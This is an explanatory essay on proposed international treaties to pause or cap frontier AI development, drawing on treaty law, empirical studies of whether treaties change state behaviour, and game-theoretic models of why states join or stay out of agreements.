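# Treaties to pause AI, and why global agreements to restrict technology often go unsigned or fail

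## What is an AI pause treaty, and how does a treaty come to bind states?

An AI pause treaty is an agreement by which states halt or cap the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI), for a time or until certain conditions are met. No such treaty exists. Researchers have published proposals for one since 2023, and in September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on President Trump to negotiate both a pause treaty and a ban on superintelligence with President Xi of China. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had also urged a slower pace, but Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both presidents seemed uninterested.

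Supporters of a pause fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, and that competition keeps any one of them from stopping. Sceptics doubt the danger or think a pause would sacrifice too many benefits. But even if a pause is a good idea, a treaty could be a poor way to get one. States have signed some agreements that changed a great deal and others that changed almost nothing, and they have declined to sign many more. The value of an AI pause treaty therefore depends on whether the states that matter would sign it and whether signing would change what they do. Some supporters also hope, more modestly, that just opening negotiations would build political momentum, so that governments might later sign a treaty that none would sign today.

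### From negotiation to withdrawal

States begin making a treaty by negotiating its text, which can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear arsenals. This example comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a draft AI treaty with long notes on its precedents. When negotiators agree on the final wording, they adopt it, which fixes the text but doesn't bind any state.

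A state next signs the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules on treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must only refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. The state accepts the treaty as binding when it ratifies it, and many constitutions give the legislature a say at that point. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent, so a president can sign a treaty that the country never joins. For example, the United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has not ratified it.

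Even then, the treaty may not be in force. Each treaty sets its own condition, usually a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by certain named states. START I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union, entered into force in 1994, three years after signature. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had taken its place.

A treaty in force binds states, which must then bind their own citizens and companies. Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An AI treaty would depend heavily on this step, since private companies own most of the data centres and train most of the models.

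States can also leave a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and no world legislature exists to impose one on the rest. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. No international body can therefore force these two countries, which lead in AI, to keep a promise. Their compliance has to come from their own interests and from what other parties can do to them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other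 on AI*, argues that restraint under a pause is rational only where each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

### How a treaty can fail

People who ask whether a treaty "worked" may mean any of three things. One is participation, which is about which states join and what share of the problem they account for. The number of parties can be misleading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and all three acquired nuclear weapons. An AI treaty with 190 parties that lacked the United States and China would miss most of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the work that advances them.

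Compliance is whether the parties do what the treaty says, and effectiveness is whether the treaty changes the outcome compared with having no treaty. Perfect compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for effectiveness. Suppose two states each plan to train a model with 100 units of computing. If a treaty limits each to 200, both will comply and nothing will change. If it limits each to 10 and one cheats by using 30, the treaty will still have removed most of the computing they had planned. Effectiveness is what anyone worried about AI should care about, but it is also the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

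Free-riding reduces participation in treaties, because a state can benefit from others' restraint without restraining itself. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, for example, still benefits from reduced warming while it keeps burning cheap coal. How far this applies to AI depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. A government that sees it as a controllable prize has a strong reason to keep developing it while everyone else pauses, but one that thinks it would destroy everyone, including its maker, gains nothing by holding out.

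To be effective, a treaty has to enter into force, include the states that matter, and require them to do something they would not have done anyway. Those states then have to comply and keep complying. A treaty can fail at any of these points. Negotiators may never agree on a text, or too few states may ratify it. The states that matter may stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

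A treaty may require nothing new, because governments that want credit for an agreement without its burdens have every reason to write down what they already intended to do. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships and listed those ships by name.

Parties may break the treaty or abandon it. North Korea did both with the NPT. It produced plutonium that it had not declared to inspectors, and it withdrew from the treaty before testing a nuclear device in 2006. One party's breach can also lead another to withdraw. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it too would no longer observe the limits.

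Fixing one of these failures can easily cause another. When negotiators soften a text to win over a reluctant government, they increase participation but make the treaty less effective. If they insist on a demanding text, nobody may sign it.

### The proposals for AI

Supporters want a treaty, and not just a national law, because they think one country cannot pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but the rest of the world did not, the pause might gain a couple of years.

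Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and no expiry date, because they think the halt might have to last decades. No particular event triggers the halt. They concede that the political will does not exist, but want a text ready for when it does. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a near miss and a groundswell of public support among the developments that might create that will.

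The draft's central provision is a cap on training compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI. Developers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

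These limits are severe. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the cap. The proposal uses a compute cap as a second-best alternative to limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

States could enforce the cap by monitoring chips. By the authors' calculation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s (an AI chip made by the American firm NVIDIA) would reach the prohibited level in under three hours, while sixteen H100s would need two years. The draft therefore gives each party 120 days to bring every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this threshold would spare nearly all private owners. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories.

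A cap on compute alone would not work for long. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by roughly a factor of three each year as researchers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and fall below the cap. So the draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The authors grant that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that the agreement would fail without this restriction.

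The United States and China would govern the arrangement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them, so the two countries could change the rules for any other country that joined without its consent. The proposal predicts that nearly all states would join anyway, either to gain access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. This is a guess, and much of the plan depends on it. The draft authorises sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, whether or not they are party to the treaty. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, a condition for which the proposal reports no readily found precedent.

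The draft covers the earlier part of a treaty's life in less detail. None of its fifteen articles is about ratification or entry into force, although the deadlines for declaring chips run from the day the agreement enters into force. The draft does come with a staged route, presented as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The two governments begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure lines of communication, make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them only in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. The early stages would place little burden or restraint on the parties, and their value depends almost wholly on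 whether they lead to the later ones.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder measure, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a compute threshold would continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Because a pause would follow only from a finding about a particular system, the treaty would be easier to join, since a government that expects its companies to pass gives up little. But the pause would also depend on tests that, according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to make reliable and comprehensive. The institutes listed in the paper in March 2025 belonged to the United States, Britain, the European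 Union, France, Japan, Singapore and Canada, so the network could not have ordered a pause in China unless China joined.

Their review of earlier proposals also shows that drafters are far from agreeing on a threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, and serve different purposes. Some trigger oversight, while others mark the point where development must stop or move to an international laboratory.

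*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a year-by-year scenario. It presents its course of action, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the plan begins in 2028 or 2029, when an American president faces AI systems on the verge of automating AI research and offers China a deal. The two countries then prohibit runaway automated research and set a shared limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together until they pause near the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Developers must publish how they train their models. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it are to be destroyed, so that neither side can race with more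 compute than it had at the start.

Plan A begins with the United States and China and later takes in every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes these other countries as observers who follow the rules with less than a real vote and in return get access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress draws so heavily on American progress. This is in tension with the claim that no country can pause alone, though the plan still includes inviting China.

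*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the president in the story binds the country far too easily, when the Senate must consent to formal treaties, Congress controls the money and courts rule on seizures of property. A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as American presidents often do, but a successor can drop one more easily than a treaty, and the president would still need money from Congress and be subject to the courts.

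The broadest of the proposals is also the least specified. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at all. The article appeared in June 2026 in *Persuasion*, an online magazine that also carries Francis Fukuyama's column, and it has sometimes passed under Fukuyama's name; its author is Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI. There is no trigger to wait for. The United States should ban such development at home now and build an international agreement with whichever countries will join, and those countries should deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The article does not mention where, short of superintelligence, the forbidden work begins. (Miotti had earlier proposed, with Akash Wasil, the threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest in the review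 by Scholefield and colleagues.)

Miotti replies to those who think rivalry with China makes such a treaty hopeless that people said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that record doesn't show that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. The treaty entered into force in 1970, when the record was already twenty-five years old, and it deals with who may have nuclear weapons, not whether their owners use them. It may have helped, but to find out we would need to know what the nuclear states, and the states that might have joined them, would have done without it.

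## How often do treaties achieve what they were written to do?

Researchers can't observe how the last fifty years would have gone without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they can study many other treaties by comparing states that joined with states that stayed out, or the same states before and after they joined. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the most ambitious attempt to combine such comparisons. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, and his colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance were the exception.

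The result from Hoffman and colleagues looks discouraging for anyone who wants an AI pause treaty, because such a treaty would not be a trade treaty. How discouraging it is depends on the methods they used and on whether the result holds for a security agreement between two powerful rivals.

### What the review found

Hoffman describes the research in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, an article for Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect in numbers. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that states have made.

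The studies measure very different things, such as trade, child labour and torture, so the team had to put the results on a single scale before averaging them. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), proposed the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the average outcomes with and without the treaty, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes vary. If members of a treaty average 6 on a ten-point scale of human rights, non-members average 5, and the standard deviation is 2, the standardised difference is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

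*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's brief for policymakers, says the finished review used Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. It shows how clearly a study can tell an effect from zero, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a treaty improves some outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. A study with 50 observations inside the treaty and 50 outside will typically give a Z-statistic of about 1, which chance could easily produce. With 800 on each side, the same effect typically gives about 4, which chance almost never produces.

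Some of the lead that trade treaties have over other treaties may come from better data. Economists can observe the trade between every pair of countries each year, and 180 countries make 16,110 pairs, whereas someone who studies torture usually gets one score per country per year. An average of Z-statistics also can't be converted into a percentage of emissions cut or a number of wars avoided.

For each policy domain, Hoffman and colleagues calculated an average effect and a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Only trade and finance treaties had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each group and how many had an enforcement mechanism (a penalty such as sanctions or expulsion).

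| Policy domain | Treaties studied | With an enforcement mechanism | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | In the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable in any of the four |

Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that the North American Free Trade Agreement increased foreign direct investment and trade between industries. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization, had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes: it reduced child labour and made migration to new member countries easier.

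The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to worse human rights practices, no improvement in health and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they ignore them. That could explain why such a treaty has no effect, but it doesn't readily explain an increase in child labour. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no countries outside it to use for comparison. They have to compare countries that joined early with those that joined late, or each country with its own past, and many other things change in a country over those years.

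The evidence that trade agreements increase trade is disputed. The economist Andrew Rose estimated in 2004 that the GATT and the WTO had done little or nothing to increase it, and economists still disagree about whether he was right. The evidence on investment is more consistent. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and found that bilateral and multilateral trade and investment agreements increased foreign direct investment on average.

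### Penalties, numbers and timing

Hoffman and colleagues also asked whether treaties did better when they made parties share information, let some body monitor the parties, set up complaint procedures, or included enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without them. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they contain enforcement mechanisms.

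Two treaties are weak evidence for such strong advice. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental, so the sample can't show that penalties make security treaties work. Governments also agree more readily to punish cheating when they already want the problem solved, and that may be why the two environmental treaties did better.

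MIRI's draft AI treaty depends on inspectors at chip clusters and factories, who would have much more power than a committee that reads reports. Human rights treaties mostly rely on such committees and ask governments to report on themselves, so the lack of any benefit from oversight and transparency may not count against the MIRI draft. Inspection may also be necessary even if it isn't enough, since a breach has to be noticed before anyone can punish it.

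Treaties did worse as the number of countries negotiating them rose. Poirier told Nautilus that the best results came from groups of fewer than about five, perhaps because small groups are more like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. Poirier and Hoffman add that large forums work by consensus, so negotiators weaken the text until every government can accept it. They call the pattern only suggestive. Small forums may have done better partly because they often negotiate about trade, where treaties did better, while UN bodies with more than a hundred members negotiate most human rights treaties. The Treaty of Asunción, one of the best performers, created a South American trade bloc with four founding members. Treaties negotiated through the WTO also did well, even though it has more than 160 members.

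Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. If treaties worked mainly by creating legal duties, one would expect the largest changes after entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that treaties work by socialisation, in which officials meet, campaigners and journalists pay attention, and governments come to accept a new standard of behaviour.

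The same pattern has other possible explanations. *Before ratification*, a study of when treaties change domestic policy, argues that a state may adopt policies early to win over a group in the partner country that could block ratification. A study that counts only changes made after ratification will leave these out, even though the state acted only because it wanted the treaty in force. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they already plan to act, in which case neither the negotiations nor the law made much difference.

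### Do treaties change states, or only sort them?

States tend to join treaties they expect to keep. Suppose that 10 per cent of a treaty's members break some rule in a given year, compared with 40 per cent of non-members. The treaty seems to have cut violations by 30 percentage points. But if 15 per cent of the members would have broken the rule without the treaty, its real effect is 5 points, and the other 25 come from existing differences between members and non-members. This selection bias affects nearly every study that Hoffman and colleagues combined, because researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random.

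Political scientists have argued about this question most closely over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments on its current account, which include payments for imports. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to restrict these payments. In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein cut the estimate to 13 points and argued that the treaty had mostly screened for governments already willing to keep their payments open.

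Von Stein used a Heckman selection model, which links two equations. One estimates how likely a country is to accept Article VIII, and the other how likely it is to restrict payments. Researchers can't observe everything that affects both decisions, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. If these unobserved causes matter, the unexplained parts of the two equations will be correlated. The model estimates this correlation and adjusts the estimated effect of the treaty accordingly.

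Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein had changed several things at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. They ran von Stein's model twice, first with the link between the equations fixed at zero to exclude hidden selection, and then with the link free to vary. The estimated effect of Article VIII fell from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points in the first year after a country's last restriction and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second, so selection accounted for about four points. Much of the remaining gap came from differences in how the researchers adjusted for the time since a country's last restriction, and changing the model's mathematical form removed about four more points.

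Simmons and Hopkins also found a flaw in the model. One of its variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it could equal 1 only for signatories. Because a value of 1 guaranteed that a country had signed, the equation had no valid solution, and the model predicted 1,232 signatures with a probability above 0.999999. They then tried matching, which compares signatories only with non-signatories that resemble them, and found effects close to the original estimate.

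Matching doesn't settle the question, though, because it pairs countries only on factors researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones. Neither the original study nor the matched one would capture a government's private determination to keep payments open. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Even von Stein's figure of 13 points was statistically significant, and it would be a respectable effect for a written promise. In von Stein's model, nearly all of the effect came within two years of a country's last restriction, after which it dropped to about one point. Simmons and Hopkins think those early years put a country on a path without restrictions.

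Simmons and Hopkins argue more broadly that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. Ratification takes political effort, so a government that doesn't intend to comply will usually stay out. A government that joins stakes its reputation, so in difficult times it will try harder to comply than an uncommitted government in the same position. Simmons and Hopkins also reject the idea that compliance before signing shows that a treaty has no effect. In one of their matched samples, future signatories went from restricting payments 70.5 per cent of the time to 65.9 per cent over the four years before they signed. Simmons and Hopkins interpret this as governments preparing to keep a promise, but a sceptic could argue that the governments had already changed policy and signed to confirm it. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

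The argument about reputation is weaker when governments can join a treaty and be praised for it without changing their behavior, as they can with human rights treaties. Studies of the Convention Against Torture disagree even about the direction of its effect. Down To Earth describes one that found less torture a year after signature and another that found more. This is partly a measurement problem. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so a country could behave better and still receive the same score. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention had better records rather than worse ones.

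Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* also found, using statistics and case studies, that ratifying human rights treaties improved practice on average. It attributed the improvement more to people within each country who had a stake in those rights than to pressure from the United Nations or other states. If so, the result would be hard to apply to AI. A citizen who has been tortured can take a claim to court, and a campaign can take it up, but it isn't clear who inside China or the United States could hold the government to a limit on training compute.

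### What "no measurable effect" means

A study may find that a treaty had no effect because it had none, or because the data are too poor to reveal one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge both possibilities in their brief, writing that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", though the brief's title mentions only the first. The second is a serious possibility here because the sample includes only five environmental treaties. With so few, a confidence interval that includes zero may also include worthwhile benefits.

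An average can also hide large differences between treaties. In their plan for the review, Hoffman and colleagues said they would combine studies liberally and expected the results to vary substantially. They chose a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average of those effects. That average could be zero because no treaty has any effect, or because some do good and others do harm. It is also a poor guide to how well any single treaty worked. Hardly anyone thinks the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did equally well, though both are environmental treaties.

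Comparisons between members and non-members can also miss a treaty's success. If a treaty persuades manufacturers to abandon a chemical, they may stop selling it everywhere, including in countries that never joined. Members and non-members then improve together, and the gap the researcher measures between them stays the same. The plan listed such spill-overs among the likely sources of bias. An AI pause might have them too, for instance if developers in non-member countries depended on research from member countries.

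The sceptical conclusion may still be right. Researchers using other methods have found plenty of disappointing treaties. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is a good test, because the policies it recommends are known to work where governments carry them out. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined whether adopting the treaty had itself reduced smoking. Global cigarette consumption was already falling before the convention was adopted in 2003, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline afterwards.

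Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in a 2025 commentary in *Nature* that most international environmental treaties have not been effective. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that Kim and Bridgewater call this "institutional paralysis", meaning that the treaties produce many meetings and decisions but have little effect on the world. This is an informed judgement by people who study these treaties closely, not a new estimate of the treaties' effects, but it agrees with the statistical result.

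### From the average to a pair of rivals

The review provides the least information about security treaties, the kind that matters most for AI. Security is only one of the four domains covered by the 28 treaties in the last row of the table. Information is limited partly because a security treaty succeeds when something doesn't happen, such as a war or a nuclear test, and these events are so rare that a study may need decades of data to detect a change in their frequency.

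A more basic gap is that the review covers only treaties among more than two countries, according to Poirier and Hoffman. That leaves out the nuclear weapons agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, including START I and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which are among the closest precedents for an American and Chinese agreement on AI. The review's good results for small forums therefore don't extend to agreements between two countries. Even if Hoffman and colleagues had included these treaties, they would have had difficulty measuring the effects with their methods, because there was no second pair of superpowers that declined to sign to compare with.

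Treaties between two countries that number in the hundreds can be studied statistically, but they are usually between countries on good terms. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* looks at defence cooperation agreements, under which two states hold joint exercises, trade arms or share classified information. These agreements led to more cooperation when the two states had extensive ties to the same third countries, which the study attributes to such ties bringing their policies together. The United States and China have few close military partners in common, so if the finding applies to them at all, it suggests they would get less out of an agreement than two allies would. But agreeing to hold back is different from cooperating on exercises, and rivals have more to gain from mutual restraint than friends do, since friends weren't going to attack each other anyway.

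Between rivals, finding out which governments are willing can be valuable in itself. In the dispute over Article VIII, such screening counts against the treaty, because if only willing governments join, the treaty has changed nothing. But suppose the American and Chinese governments would each prefer to pause if they were confident that the other would too, and neither is confident. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty that only revealed that both governments were willing could then lead both to pause, although neither would have done so alone. A study that assessed each country's prior willingness separately would record no effect.

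This only works if signing would hurt a government that is unwilling to comply. Simmons and Hopkins could assume that for the IMF, because a country's trading partners can see when it accepts Article VIII and then restricts payments. A government that signed an AI pause treaty but kept a secret cluster of chips would face no penalty until someone found the cluster, and in the meantime it would be training models while its rival had stopped.

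## Why do states stay out of treaties they would gain from?

Instead of signing a treaty and cheating, a government can stay out and still benefit from other countries' restraint. This free-riding can be attractive even when the government would be better off with the treaty than with no treaty at all. Economists have studied how much free-riding reduces participation, mostly in climate treaties. Their standard result is that only two or three countries will join when cooperation would bring large gains.

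The theory comes largely from the economist Scott Barrett. No third party can enforce an agreement between states, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies self-enforcing agreements, which no party gains by leaving or breaking. To work out who would join, economists use a test they first devised for cartels. Firms in a cartel all profit from high prices, but each would profit more by leaving the others to keep prices high. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability).

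### Ten countries

A simple model has ten identical countries. Each benefits from the world's total restraint, Q, but bears the burden of its own, q, so its net gain is Q − q²/2. Restraint might mean coal left in the ground or chips left idle. Because q is squared, each further unit of restraint is a greater burden than the one before. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the restraint that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

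Without a treaty, each country adds restraint until the cost of a little more equals the benefit to itself, which happens at 1 unit. Total restraint is then 10, and each country gets a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 0.5, or 9.5. But every unit benefits all ten countries, so if they all cooperate, each restrains by 10 units. Total restraint is then 100, and each country gets 100 − 50 = 50.

A treaty among all ten would still collapse. If one country left, it would go back to restraining by 1. The other nine would restrain by 9 each, because they would consider only their own nine countries' benefits. Total restraint would be 82, and the country that left would get 81.5 instead of the 50 it would get by staying.

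| Members | Each member restrains by | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

A member gains by leaving if an outsider's payoff one row up is higher than its own. A member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and economists usually assume that an indifferent country stays. A fourth country that joined would see its payoff fall from 15.5 to 14. Raising its own restraint from 1 to 4 would reduce its payoff by 7.5, while total restraint would rise by only 6 (3 units of its own and 1 from each existing member). The stable coalition therefore has three members, who get 11.5 each while outsiders get 15.5. Total restraint rises from 10 to 16, compared with 100 if every country joined.

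In general, the mth country to join gains −(m − 1)(m − 3)/2, which is zero for the third country and negative for every later one. This doesn't depend on the number of countries in the world, so the coalition would have three members even in a world of two hundred countries. Making restraint less burdensome doesn't enlarge the coalition either. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) solves a version in which the burden and benefit of restraint can vary, and finds that both cancel out. A lighter burden makes membership more valuable, but it makes free-riding more valuable in the same proportion.

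### Two countries

The prospects for a treaty look much better if only the United States and China matter. If the example had just two countries, each would restrain by 1 and get 1.5 without a treaty, and restrain by 2 and get 2.0 with one. If either left, no coalition would remain, so both would go back to restraining by 1 and getting 1.5. Neither would have a reason to leave, so full cooperation would be stable.

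This assumes that each country would notice if the other stopped restraining. If one secretly restrained by 1 while the other kept to 2, the cheat would get 2.5. Harstad points out that compliance can be harder to secure than participation because a cheat benefits from the others' restraint until they find out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, had concluded that the real constraint is deterring free-riders, not enforcing compliance. That may be true of a treaty with many potential members and visible behaviour, but compliance is probably the harder problem between two countries that can hide what they are doing.

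The model also assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff, but rivals care about relative power too. In the extreme case where two governments care only about their lead over each other, neither has any reason to sign an equal treaty, because the lead is zero with or without it. A government that restrained by 1 while its rival restrained by 2 would get a payoff of 2.5 against the rival's 1, a lead of 1.5. Most governments presumably care about both their own payoff and their lead, so they would still gain from an equal treaty but would be more tempted to cheat than in the simple model.

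An AI pause would also be hard to make equal. The leading country would give up a chance to widen its lead, and the country behind would have to accept second place for as long as the pause lasted, so either could refuse a treaty that would make both safer.

### How robust is the small coalition?

Real treaties often have far more than three members, and some economists think the theory is too pessimistic. Barrett had already found that the number of countries able to cooperate varies by problem, from fewer than three to two hundred, but that global cooperation survives only when the gains from it are small.

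*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows why with an example of ten countries. Each can restrain by one unit or not at all, and each unit gives every country a benefit of 1. If a unit costs 7.5, at least eight countries must act together before restraint is worthwhile for them. A coalition of eight is also stable, because if one country left, the other seven would gain only 7 each from restraint that cost them 7.5. They would stop, and the country that left would lose the benefit of their restraint. If a unit costs 1.5, two countries are enough, and no third would join them. Full cooperation would be worth 2.5 to each country in the first case and 8.5 in the second, but the stable coalition achieves 80 per cent of the total possible gain in the first and 20 per cent in the second.

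Karp and Simon mainly challenge economists' near-universal assumption that the cost of each further unit of restraint rises at a steady or increasing rate. They prove that, if benefits are proportional to total restraint, this assumption alone limits a stable coalition to three members. But the assumption need not hold, because a country might make its first emissions cuts by adjusting old power stations and later ones by building solar plants, whose cost per unit hardly rises.

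Suppose that in the ten-country example the cost of one more unit of restraint rises from 1 to 9 as before, but then takes another 64 units, instead of one, to rise from 9 to 10. Nine members would still restrain by 9 units each, but ten members would restrain by 73 each. Each of the ten would get 81.5, exactly what it would get by leaving, so the treaty of all ten is now stable. Each country stays because, if it left, the other nine would reduce their restraint from 73 units each to 9. A treaty of three is also still stable, and the model does not determine which of the two would form.

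*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) describes another way large coalitions can form. In its model, a treaty can limit emissions but can't specify how much each country invests in clean technology. A country with many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest too little when a negotiation is coming up, which economists call the hold-up problem. A large coalition avoids this by signing a long agreement. If one expected member stays out, the others may sign a short agreement instead and wait for it to join. They invest less in the meantime, which hurts the free-rider too, so it has a reason to join at the outset.

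The size of the coalition depends on how expensive the technology is compared with using less energy. If a payoff in the next period is worth nine-tenths of a payoff now, Harstad's formulas allow a coalition of up to 21 countries when the two cost parameters are equal. The limit falls to nine when the technology parameter is 1.2 times the other, and back to three when it is ten times the other. Eichner and Kollenbach, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that the result also depends on how long the technology takes to build. If countries have a cheap option they can build quickly, the hold-up problem disappears and the coalition shrinks again.

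This mechanism probably wouldn't help an AI pause. Countries build too little clean energy when a climate treaty is about to lapse, and all of them suffer. But if an AI pause were about to lapse, they would have reason to stockpile chips, which would put each country in a stronger position if the race resumed.

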